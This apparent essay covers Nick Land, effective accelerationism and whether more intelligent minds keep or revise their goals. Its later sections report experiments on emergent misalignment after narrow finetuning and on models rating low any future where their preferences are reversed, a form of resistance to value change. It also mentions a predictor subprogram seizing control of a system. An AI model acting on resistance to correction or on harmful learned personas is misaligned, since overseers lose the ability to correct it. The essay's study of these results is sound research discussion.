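### The will of the universe

The *Notes* conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe". A commenter below the text imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that doesn't give the woman a reason to die.

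It is also unclear why anyone would need to follow this will. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that someone thrown from an aeroplane doesn't get to choose whether to obey gravity. Similarly, nobody would need a movement to support acceleration if physics made it inevitable, and if people can slow it down, they still have a choice about whether to do so.

Verdon and bayeslord could drop the phrase without losing much. At the start of their list, successful matter turns free energy into entropy, but by the end a successful civilisation turns it into "utility". They don't define utility or explain how it relates to entropy, and a forest fire produces a lot of entropy but little that is useful. Their aim is clearer when they argue that we should spread beyond the solar system to maintain "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself". Many people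 with no interest in thermodynamics would share that aim, though they might disagree about whether the fastest possible growth is the best way to achieve it.

*What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?*, a post on LessWrong, gives a much harsher reading. It suggests that a committed accelerationist would see rising entropy as the true goal of the universe, and human desires for love and friendship as a rebellion against it. The founders' text doesn't support this. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, another critical essay on LessWrong, calls the accusation that Verdon doesn't care about consciousness "literally entirely false".

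Verdon cares about consciousness, but he expects evolution to produce and preserve it. He and bayeslord suppose that it appears once intelligence is complex enough, and they tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, capable minds that experience nothing, because conscious ones would outcompete them. The LessWrong essay rightly treats this as a crux. Bostrom's "Disneyland without children" is an economy in which zombies have displaced conscious minds. Nobody has shown that being conscious helps a machine compete. If it doesn't, rapid growth could destroy consciousness, the thing Verdon most wants to spread.

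His optimism therefore depends on what competition favours. He and bayeslord don't argue that a superintelligence with pointless goals is impossible, so their position is compatible with Bostrom's thesis. Like Land in his argument from selection, they expect better minds to win, but by "better" they mean conscious as well as intelligent.

### Where Land and e/acc differ

| | Land | Verdon and bayeslord |
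|---|---|---|
| Source of value | Intelligence is good in itself | The universe favours the growth of civilisation and intelligence, and people should help |
| Fate of humans | Machines use and then replace them | Consciousness continues in non-biological bodies |
| Markets | Capital is an intelligence escaping from human control | Markets are how civilisation thinks and adapts |
| Outlook | Neither optimistic nor pessimistic | Faith that the process leads somewhere better |
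| Entropy | Intelligence reduces it locally | Successful life and intelligence produce more of it |

Effective accelerationism is closest to Land on the fate of humans. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist, and in the *Notes* he and bayeslord declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. But they want something they value in humans to survive the change. Land gives no assurance that it would, and he often writes as though nothing of value would be lost if it didn't.

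Land and effective accelerationism differ over entropy partly in emphasis, since a growing civilisation, like a refrigerator, would create order in one place and disorder elsewhere. But the order created and the disorder produced are very different measures of success. A data centre and a heater can produce the same amount of entropy, but only the data centre could produce the improbable, self-correcting order that Land calls intelligence. Land's measure is the better one, even though his definition of intelligence doesn't exclude paperclip maximisers.

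Land has also used "entropy" to mean plain decay. In October 2025 he told Sobchak that "the acceleration isn't progress" but "a kind of entropy with speed attached", because political and cultural structures were falling apart faster than anyone could understand. Asked whether he was optimistic or pessimistic, he replied that these were emotional categories that didn't apply, a view that effective accelerationism can't easily share because it promises people a better future.

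### Citation, vocabulary and resemblance

Verdon and bayeslord credit Land explicitly in one place, for the idea on which they most resemble him. In a footnote to the *Notes*, they say that he also emphasised the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence, in what they call "his original founding text for accelerationism".

Andreessen went further in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023). He credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets, and he ends with a list of more than fifty "patron saints" of techno-optimism, including Land, Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace and John Galt, the hero of a novel by Ayn Rand. The people on the list disagree with one another, so Andreessen can't agree with all of them. He also reverses Land's view of the machine, insisting that it serves human beings and may be the most pro-human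 thing there is. D'Ancona observes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that Land would firmly deny being an optimist.

Andreessen and his colleagues have stayed interested in accelerationism. In August 2025, his firm posted *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), a podcast conversation that covers the thermodynamic roots of e/acc. Two months later, partners at the firm discussed Land with a colleague in *Monitoring the Situation #3*, subtitled "Who Is Nick Land?" (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025).

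Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence, since people can borrow a word without its argument. Land wrote of a "technocapital singularity" in the 1990s, and Verdon and bayeslord use the same phrase for the end point of their process. *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Hsu's interview with Verdon for a documentary, has a chapter called "Hyperstition vs AI Doom". The unit at Warwick invented the word "hyperstition". It suits a movement that hopes to bring about a good future by talking about it, although Land's best-known prophecy was that nothing human would survive.

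Other similarities may not come from Land. He and the accelerationists distrust central control, but so did much of the early internet industry. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* describes a 1994 BBC documentary in which Land said that companies, computers and societies were moving from central command towards networks. Esther Dyson and Howard Rheingold, two much more mainstream writers on technology, said similar things in the same programme. Verdon and bayeslord also like the idea of many small "network states" competing for members and capital. This resembles the neoreactionary idea of exit, but they credit it to the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan.

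The founders of effective accelerationism probably also came to the physics independently of Land. Land had cited Prigogine's work on dissipative structures in 1992, but Verdon, a physicist, hardly needed Land to find Jeremy England's work.

Acid Horizon's podcast episode *Effective Accelerationism*, with the critic who writes as Xenogothic, is subtitled "Nick Land for Tech Bros". The joke fairly describes the founders' vocabulary but overstates how much of Land's philosophy they adopted. Their list contains nothing like his argument about Gandhi's second pill or his claim that a superintelligence would outgrow any goal people gave it.

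### Land and his new readers

Land has not claimed credit for the movement. When Compact asked in 2025 how far his influence extended in the technology industry, he said he had "no idea" and wasn't in regular contact with anyone there. He added that the question got things backwards, because on his theory Silicon Valley hadn't got its ideas from him, and both were receiving the same ideas from the future. This makes his influence impossible to test, since the theory fits equally well whether engineers read him or reached those ideas without him.

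Land might judge e/acc much as he judges a group of Marxists who want to speed capitalism up because they expect it to make human labour unnecessary. In Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, he has theoretical objections to their position, but says that if they recommend acceleration, "then I'm your brother". It doesn't matter to him that they expect a different outcome. By that standard, he could welcome Verdon and Andreessen as allies while thinking them wrong about where acceleration leads. They might have more reason to object to him, since they support acceleration for the sake of results he doesn't expect.

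Land's reputation has grown. Prospect once noted that he lacked the access of Yarvin, who reportedly had money from the investor Peter Thiel and the attention of Donald Trump's adviser Steve Bannon. By late 2025, Spike Art Magazine found Land "suddenly everywhere", with long articles in Compact and the Financial Times. Around the same time, the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson's audience that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley", where Flynn thought people were using AI to summon demons. D'Ancona writes that every self-respecting "tech bro" owns a well-thumbed copy of *Fanged Noumena*.

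Land first met Yarvin in person in San Francisco in February 2026. The following month, RealClearBooks reposted a magazine profile titled "Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher."

All this is good evidence that Land has become famous among people in technology and that some of them enjoy reading him, but poor evidence that he has changed what they build. Flynn and d'Ancona don't point to a decision at an AI company that would have gone differently without him. Investors and engineers already had strong reasons to develop AI quickly, including money and competition.

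Land admits he misjudged recent politics. In the early 2010s he dismissed elections and put his hopes in exit, but elections then brought people with views similar to his close to power. He told Compact that since Trump's return to office he had been in "back to the drawing board mode".

### After the calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. This is awkward for e/acc, which presents itself as speaking for people who build technology against people who fear it, because Amodei and Altman run two of the companies that have developed AI fastest.

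An accelerationist can reply that leading companies stand to gain from rules that hold back their competitors. The New Atlantis had already reported this suspicion about OpenAI and other large laboratories after the 2023 letter. The suspicion is reasonable, and people should look carefully at which rules the companies propose. But a warning can be both self-interested and correct. Verdon, who founded a computing company, and Andreessen, an investor, also have money at stake, and that doesn't refute their arguments either.

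E/acc was always a loose online label, so nobody can say confidently how many followers it still has. People still share its attitude, though the jokes have faded, and it has supporters in government. Sobchak describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House.

The calls for a slower pace have not settled the argument either. If the companies slow down together, they will have shown that competitors can restrain themselves, which Land thinks very unlikely. That would not answer Verdon's question of whether slowing down was wise. If they try and fail, Land will have been right about competition, but that will not support Verdon's hope that the result will be good for conscious beings.

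The movement's more moderate defenders don't rely on thermodynamics. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described radical libertarian who is "more moderate in practice" says the technology world needs a strong dose of libertarianism. The New Atlantis presents e/acc as a corrective to years of gloom, and as encouragement to make definite plans instead of backing away from what people don't understand.

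This defence has some force, because caution can do harm too. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a two-year delay means 20,000 people die, and they will probably never know they could have been saved. Those who want to slow AI down have to count such losses. Accelerationists in turn have to say how likely they think an irreversible disaster is, and why, and they can't get that probability from England's equation.

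In an online discussion in March 2023, the musician Grimes raised a more practical problem with e/acc's founders. "You are freaking people out," she told them, warning that they were making people panic and push for the government regulation that e/acc had set out to prevent.

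## Whether a more intelligent mind would revise its final goals

Yudkowsky, Land and Negarestani disagree about whether a mind would change its final goals just by becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky thinks that a mind with a definite final goal would nearly always keep it. Land thinks a superintelligence would drop whatever goal people gave it and pursue intelligence instead. Negarestani thinks it would be open to reasons for changing its goals. Verdon and bayeslord expect competition between minds to turn out well, but they hardly consider whether a single mind would change its goals as it became more intelligent.

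Jessica Taylor, who blogs as jessicata, thinks Yudkowsky and Land are both wrong. In 2024 she followed her review of Land's blog with an argument that didn't rely on his ideas. She defends the obliqueness thesis, which says that greater intelligence tends to change a mind's values but doesn't lead every mind to the same ones. Her view lies between orthogonality and Land's diagonal, which she takes to mean that all minds converge on one goal as they become more intelligent.

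### Coherence and the money pump

Taylor's main argument is about coherence, meaning roughly that an agent's preferences fit together. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes three offers:

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $1 |
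| 2 | C and $1 | B | $2 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $3 |

The agent now has A again and is 3 dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the circuit until the money runs out. Philosophers call this a money pump. An intelligent agent would notice the problem and would have a reason to reverse one of its preferences, but any of the three would do:

- if it comes to prefer A to C, its ranking is A, B, C
- if it comes to prefer B to A, its ranking is B, C, A
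- if it comes to prefer C to B, its ranking is C, A, B

Each cure puts a different item at the top, and nothing about the money pump favours one over another.

With more options, coherence rules out a larger share of possible preferences but still leaves many. Ten options make 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to choose between the members of every pair. Only about one in ten million of these has no cycles, which leaves 3,628,800 coherent rankings. If one of the ten options is a universe full of paperclips, it comes first in a tenth of these rankings.

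Checking preferences against one another takes a lot of computation, so Taylor expects unintelligent agents to have many inconsistent preferences and intelligent ones to have few. Preferences would then change predictably as intelligence grows, which she thinks refutes the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Land can't use this argument to support his preferred goal, because coherence gives no more reason to pursue it than to make paperclips.

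An orthogonalist can accept nearly all of this. The argument concerns how well an agent's preferences fit together, whereas the worry about paperclip maximisers concerns what the agent wants. An agent with muddled preferences about paperclips could become more intelligent, make those preferences coherent, and still want paperclips. The pressure towards coherence may also be weaker in practice than in the example, since the agent could stop trading, and there may be nobody to exploit it.

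### Separating beliefs from values

Taylor also doubts that we can divide a mind neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay put. Suppose Anna and Ben are each deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Anna thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. She gives carrying the umbrella a value of 8 if it rains and 2 if it's sunny, and leaving it at home a value of 0 if it rains and 6 if it's sunny. Her expected values are

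carry: ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5
leave: ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3

Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine, but he cares half as much about what happens in the rain:

carry: ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 2 = 3⅓
leave: ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 6 = 2

Ben's results are two thirds of Anna's, so they make the same choice, and we can't tell from that choice that their beliefs and values both differ. According to Taylor, hardly anyone thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence. Taylor argues that if we can move something from an agent's beliefs to its values and still describe the same behaviour, it would be surprising if values were independent of intelligence.

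She considers this one of her weaker arguments. A natural reply is that Ben could look up the weather records and learn that rain is no more common than sunshine. If he still cared half as much about the rain, both his options would be worth 3, and he would no longer have a reason to copy Anna. Evidence can therefore separate beliefs from values, at least when it is available.

Taylor uses logical induction, a model developed at MIRI of reasoning with limited computing power, to think about questions that no evidence can settle. It works like a market in which programs bet on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor refuted. Nothing forces the market to settle on one particular probability for these statements, so two markets could run forever and still disagree.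 But the prices keep changing as the programs find connections between statements. Taylor suspects that values also change with thought without converging on a single answer.

This is a good model of how a thinker might revise its values, but it doesn't show that every thinker has to. A programmer could use the market only for predictions and write the goal separately. Taylor replies that MIRI's researchers often tried designs that separated the two and kept finding ways the designs could fail. For example, a search for good predictors might turn up a program with goals of its own, which could then take over the system. These failures suggest that the separation is hard to engineer, but they don't show that it is impossible.

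### When the concepts behind a goal change

Greater intelligence also changes the concepts a mind uses to state its goals. Suppose an agent wants to own the greatest possible weight of gold, and thinks of weight as a fixed property of each bar. It then learns that weight is the pull of gravity on a bar's mass. A one-kilogram bar weighs about 9.8 newtons on the Earth's surface and would weigh about 25 at Jupiter's cloud tops. The agent now has to decide whether its goal requires collecting more gold or moving the gold it has to Jupiter.

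Neither physics nor the original goal determines whether the agent should pursue mass or weight. While the agent knew only the Earth, more mass always meant more weight, so it never had to choose between them. According to the argument about Gandhi's first pill, an agent judges a possible new goal by its present one. Here the present goal has split into two, so the agent has no standard for choosing between them.

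Much the same could happen to paperclips, since a sufficiently advanced engineer could make many things that are paperclips in some respects but not others. The problem is worse for human values. People disagree about whether someone survives if a machine copies their brain into software and destroys the original, partly because our idea of survival developed when nobody could do this. Taylor asks what a rabbit would want done with the stars, and she thinks present human values are not much better suited than a rabbit's to the questions a superintelligence would face.

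Researchers at MIRI looked for a general method of translating a goal from old concepts into new ones, and Taylor finds their proposals unsatisfactory. She compares the problem to correcting a floor plan. If the old plan only lacked detail, we could add the detail and keep everything else. If the house has more rooms than the plan shows, and different doors between them, we have to distort the old plan to fit the new one, and there are several ways to do this. Choosing the smallest distortion doesn't help, because we would first have to decide how to measure distortion. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, replied that the failure to find a method so far is very weak evidence that none exists.

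This argument implies that some revision of goals is likely, but not that the revisions will be large. Both versions of the gold collector still want gold, and neither is closer to valuing kindness, or to valuing intelligence as Land does.

Taylor nevertheless guesses that the truth is close to Land's diagonal, perhaps 3 degrees away, though she admits she doesn't know exactly what the number would measure. In her review she argues that a friendly superintelligence and a paperclip maximiser would behave alike for a very long time. Both would turn most of the Earth into computers, harvest the sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy, and they would disagree only about what to do with it all, perhaps millions of years later. This seems doubtful for the friendly machine, which might want to leave the Earth as it is for the people living there. Even if Taylor is right, the two machines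 would share only the Omohundro drives, and most people care whether the result is a civilisation or paperclips.

### Gandhi's other options

Taylor's review also started an argument about Land's pill, which would make Gandhi much more intelligent but might change his values. Land presents the choice as yes or no. Wei Dai objected that Gandhi has many other options. He could compare several ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to damage his values. He could first try to work out what values are, or what it means to preserve one. He could also study which ways of thinking tend to reach correct conclusions in philosophy, and only then apply them to his own values.

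This is a good reply to Land's claim that anyone who refuses the pill has put something above intelligence. Someone who turns down an untested drug isn't necessarily against medicine. All of Dai's alternatives involve thinking, and a person who chose one of them would be using intelligence to decide how to improve it.

Taylor agreed that Land was overconfident, but she thought the pill stood for the ordinary process of thinking hard about ethics. She argued that this can make people wiser and will change their values along the way, so Dai's cautious Gandhi would be taking small doses of the pill by thinking about ethics. Dai wasn't convinced, because some people study ethics, decide there are no moral facts, and conclude that they should keep the values they have. He thought they were too sure of themselves, but they show that we don't know whether correct thinking about ethics has to change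 anyone's values.

Another commenter defended Land by comparing a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human being, in order of increasing intelligence. He argued that curiosity and the desire for more intelligence increase with intelligence. He added that we should be glad our distant ancestors didn't refuse to become like us on the grounds that they couldn't have understood our values.

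The line-up shows a real pattern, but it may not extend to machines, because curiosity helps animals find food and avoid predators. Our gratitude to our ancestors is also weak evidence, because whoever such a process produces is likely to approve of it, and a paperclip maximiser would be just as glad that its designers hadn't stopped.

### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reach a conclusion close to Negarestani's without using Hegel. They think the standard argument that AI threatens human survival has two premises:

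1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

They accept both premises, but they think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the word does change meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

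Müller and Cannon argue that using instrumental intelligence in both premises would not repair the argument, because a program with only that ability, such as a chess computer, is harmless: it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, they say, it would have to think about its situation more broadly and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

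Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. Critics of its designers expect it to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing everyone to improve its chances, but never to consider that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out so much would stop there, and say that "the line seems to be arbitrary".

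Häggström answers that they confuse being able to consider a thought with accepting it. A superintelligence can consider any thought that we can, including the thought that some things matter more than Go, but that doesn't mean it will accept it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence also helps us reject false claims. Häggström says that for a machine that cares only about Go, "better" just means "leading to more wins", so it is false that anything is better than winning.

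This is too quick, because Müller and Cannon are asking about a sense of "better" that we can use to judge goals themselves. But Häggström doesn't need to settle what the word means. The machine could understand our sense of it perfectly, agree that by our standards some things are better than winning at Go, and carry on playing. A thought experiment in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a LessWrong thread in which Müller and Cannon took part, makes this easier to imagine. You learn that everyone you love is in a secret prison, that the people around you are unconscious simulations, and that the prisoners will go free only if White wins a particular game of Go. You would then bribe, cheat and seize power to make White win, and if one of the simulations told you that other things were more important, you would understand the words and ignore them.

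Another participant offered AIXI-tl, a version of the ideal agent AIXI with limited computing time, as an example of a superintelligence whose goals never change. Müller and Cannon had already written that agents like AIXI cannot revise their goals, so such agents can't show what happens when an agent does reflect on its goals. That is a fair answer about reflection, though an agent like AIXI-tl could still be dangerous.

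The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't discover that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström replied that a machine that changed its goal for that reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. He later admitted that this reply was partly circular, because he had assumed that minds can have stable final goals, which was part of what he was defending.

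He therefore describes the possibilities more generally, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong. He pictures a mind's final goal moving through the space of all possible goals as the mind reflects. If orthogonality is right, most goals are places where it could come to rest. At the other extreme, there is only one resting place, which might be Land's, or the true morality if there is one that motivates everyone who understands it. There could also be an intermediate number, with the starting goal determining where the mind ends up, just as rain falling on a mountain range ends up in one of several lakes depending on where it lands. In a human example from the LessWrong thread, an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might both become far more intelligent and remain nationalists, because their attachment to their countries came from history rather than logic. In this intermediate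 case, designers couldn't choose just any final goal for their machine, but they could try to give it a starting goal that would lead to the resting place they prefer.

How much of this applies to real machines depends on whether their goals are programmed. One participant in the thread compared a machine with a programmed goal to a traveller with a satellite navigator, who never wonders which way to go because every direction comes with a number. Another replied that a machine without a programmed goal has no such navigator. The AI systems in wide use today are mostly language models. Nobody writes a final goal into them, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether they have anything like one.

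### Preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the kind of coherence that Taylor describes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models which event in a pair they would prefer. They asked about each pair several times, in both orders, because models often favour the first option.

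They then tried to fit each model's answers with a utility function, which gives every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The chance of the model choosing x over y should then be

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a difference into a probability. For example, if x averages 2, y averages 1 and each has a variance of ½, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. If the model's answers are a jumble, no choice of values will fit them well.

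The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. The researchers also looked for cycles like the one in the money pump. A model answering at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The rate was below 1 per cent in the largest models.

The values were sometimes strange. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might well deny this if asked directly. Presumably no one at OpenAI intended this preference. The result illustrates Taylor's point that preferences can be consistent without being sensible.

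Larger models also had more similar preferences. This looks like movement towards a diagonal, but the researchers suspect it happened because the models learned from much of the same text. The preferences also didn't become more like the ones Land would predict. More capable models were less inclined to favour outcomes that gave AI coercive power, and their preference for other kinds of power didn't change. This is only weak evidence against Land, because he was writing about much more advanced machines and developers train their models not to seek power.

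One result resembles Gandhi's refusal of the first pill. Researchers asked models to rank futures in which the models' preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rank these futures low when the reversal mattered most by their present values. But the models were only answering questions, and the researchers say the result doesn't show that models resist actual attempts to change them.

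Later experiments cast doubt on how deep this coherence goes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. For example, someone who would choose a treatment that relieves most of a disease's symptoms over a new park should also choose a treatment that relieves all of them over the park. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the earlier outcomes, from least to most attractive. They then had the model choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, and checked whether it chose an outcome at least as often each time that outcome improved.

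GPT-5.4 passed this test in only 41.3 per cent of cases, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 54.1 per cent. When the researchers let the models reason before answering, these scores rose to 58.6 and 74.3 per cent, and the score of the smallest model in the family rose from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. One small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, so a model could get these scores even if its preferences mostly make sense. Still, the results suggest that Taylor's claim needs refining, because reasoning before answering made the models' preferences more coherent but greater size didn't reliably do so.

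Stated preferences must also affect behaviour to count as goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first ranked the preferences of seven models and found them highly consistent. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices the researchers had set aside for checking. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, accident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would pay for something the model had ranked either high or low.

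Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised. They chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models doing the work could have tried harder, because when the researchers simply urged them to do their best, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The sponsor did affect their work when the money was to go to something plainly harmful. That work won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work with no sponsor.

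A person who badly wanted something would usually work harder to get it. These models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, or they may treat preferences as answers to a kind of question rather than as things to pursue. Either way, their rankings are poor evidence about what final goals a more capable machine would have, or whether it would keep them. The rankings also don't count against Bostrom's claim about possible minds.

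### Narrow training and broad changes

Other experiments change a model's behavior and examine how far the change spreads. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original study, in which Jan Betley and colleagues further trained language models on code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

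Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that came with an educational purpose, such as teaching a security course. Since that insecure code was nearly the same as the code that did have the effect, the affected models seem to have learned something about the character of whoever would secretly write bad code for a user, as well as the code itself.

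*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports where that character may come from. A language model's internal state as it works is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers found a small set of directions in this space that four unrelated kinds of bad training all used, and that existed before any of that training began. When they removed this part of the model's state throughout that training, the rate of broadly harmful answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added it to a model that had received no bad training, the rate rose to as much as 45.4 per cent.

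Protecting models in advance has proved hard. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose original training text differed in how it treated AI, including one that had seen extra text about alignment. That model behaved better at first, but after further training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, all four gave similarly extreme answers.

These results are good evidence that people can build capable systems with bad values, even by accident. A fairly small amount of training turned a helpful model into a harmful one, and the model's abilities did not prevent this. The results are a problem for anyone who hopes that a machine will keep decent values because it learned from human beings how to reason.

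But these results also count against the idea that engineers could set each value separately. When the trainers changed one habit, many others changed too, which fits Taylor's suspicion that values are tangled up with the rest of a mind. But the small set of directions suggests that a large part of a model's character sits in a component that researchers can find and remove. To use this against Taylor, they would have to show that removing the component leaves the model's knowledge and reasoning unchanged, and that the same is true of much more capable systems.

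### A more direct test

In all these experiments, researchers either questioned a model or retrained it. They never let a model reflect on its goals and then change them, which is the case Land, Yudkowsky and Negarestani disagree about.

A better experiment would begin with models at several levels of ability, trained on different texts so that any agreement couldn't come from shared training data. Researchers would train them to pursue different goals and check that they did so even when that required a sacrifice. They would then give each model a long time to think about its goal and discuss it with others, and let it choose the training for its own next version. After many rounds, the researchers would examine the models' behavior as well as their stated goals.

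If the most capable models kept their different goals, that would support Yudkowsky. If they gave up goals they couldn't justify to the others, that would give Negarestani the evidence he lacks. Land would need them to end up pursuing intelligence for its own sake, whatever goals they started with, and to do so more reliably the more capable they were. Taylor would expect most goals to change but not to converge on a single one, and the number of different goals the models settled on would be a way to measure her angle. One very capable model that kept a pointless goal throughout would confirm Bostrom's claim, at least up to that level of ability, but models that changed their goals could not refute it, however many there were.

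Researchers could safely give this much control over training only to models too weak to do harm with it. They would then have to guess whether a superintelligence would behave the same way.

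## Whether competition leaves only the goal of growth

Land's argument from competition is stronger than his argument about self-examination because it doesn't require any mind to change its values. A mind could reflect on its goal at length, decide to keep it, and still lose to a rival that grew faster. The argument requires only that minds grow at different rates because of their goals, and that the competition goes on long enough.

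### A tenth of a percentage point

An illustration with invented numbers shows how little it takes. Two agents start with equal resources. One, the grower, reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a period. The other, the spender, uses a little of its income on something it values for its own sake, and grows by 9.9 per cent. After t periods the spender's share of the total is

1.099ᵗ / (1.1ᵗ + 1.099ᵗ)

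| Periods | Spender's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 1% |

The spender keeps getting richer, but its share of the total wealth shrinks. This smaller share matters if the grower can use its greater size to take what the spender has, or if the two are dividing up something limited.

A saver added to the model values the same thing as the spender but avoids the spender's mistake of acting on its goal too early. Like a patient paperclip maximiser, it reinvests everything until the competition is over. It is always exactly as large as the grower, so after 5,000 periods each has just under half the total, and the saver can start spending.

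The example also assumes that growth can continue for 5,000 periods, which is impossible if growing means acquiring matter. Agents that began with one atom each and grew by 10 per cent a period would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, about 10⁸⁰, after roughly 1,930 periods. The spender would still have about 15 per cent then. Land could reply that a mind can also grow by using its matter better, but that presumably has limits too.

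### Colonists who wait

Carl Shulman, who has written about AI and the far future, made the case for the saver in 2012. He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, not to Land. Hanson had worried that civilisations racing to colonise space would burn up most of what they reached in order to go slightly faster, and Shulman asked whether a civilisation with better aims could keep up.

Shulman imagined two groups of space colonizers. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as quickly as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe must carry an enormous amount of information about navigation and manufacturing. An instruction to start making happy lives once there is nowhere left to go might increase that information by a billionth, and storing the information accounts for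 only a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

If the supply of unclaimed stars were endless, even this handicap would eventually be ruinous. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race to claim new stars will end. Near the end, the Eudaimonians can stop sacrificing star systems for speed, because few new places will be left to reach.

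The trillionth is a guess, but Shulman's conclusion would hold even if the real figure were many times larger. Hanson accepted the main point in a comment, though he thought the plan required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Shulman's reply works for any goal that can be postponed. A civilisation of paperclip maximisers could use the same strategy, so his argument supports the orthogonalists' fears as much as anyone's hopes.

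### When waiting fails

The saver can act on its goal only if the competition ends or eases enough for it to stop reinvesting safely. If that never happens, it will keep its goal forever without acting on it. Bostrom's thesis would still be true, because a very intelligent mind with an odd goal would exist. But nobody could tell that mind from a grower by watching it, and Land would be right about everything that happened.

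Much therefore depends on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack. If holding a star system takes a tenth of what it produces, its owner can use the rest for happy lives or paperclips, but nothing is left for either if holding it takes everything. When a commenter raised this problem, Shulman pointed to the vast distances between stars, and added that a colony under threat could at least use up its resources quickly on what it valued.

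The saver is also at a greater disadvantage if goals are hard to check. If it builds thousands of copies of itself, it has to make sure each one will spend as planned, and a copy that has lost the goal will behave just like the others until it is time to spend. If the checks slow growth by a tenth of a percentage point, the saver is in the same position as the spender. A system that wants there to be more intelligence, no matter whose, can skip the checks, but one that wants its own growth also has to guard against disloyal copies. So the saver is at a disadvantage only against the more selfless kind of grower, which is the kind Land admires.

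Goals can also drift. Fish that live in dark caves often lose their sight over many generations, partly because blindness does them no harm there. A goal that a system doesn't act on can be lost in the same way, since copies without it grow just as well. If each copying has a one in a thousand chance of losing the goal, fewer than 1 per cent of the copies will still have it after 5,000 copyings in a row.

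Computers can copy much more reliably than fish. If a machine stores three versions of the goal and goes with the majority, and errors strike each version independently, the chance of losing the goal at each copying falls to about three in a million. After 5,000 copyings, more than 98 per cent of the copies still have the goal, and storing more versions would raise that share. Shulman relied on this kind of error correction. But it protects only the wording of a goal, and a mind that keeps redesigning itself also has to keep interpreting that wording. Backups would not help the gold collector decide what its goal means once it discovers that weight varies from planet to planet.

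### The 2026 debate

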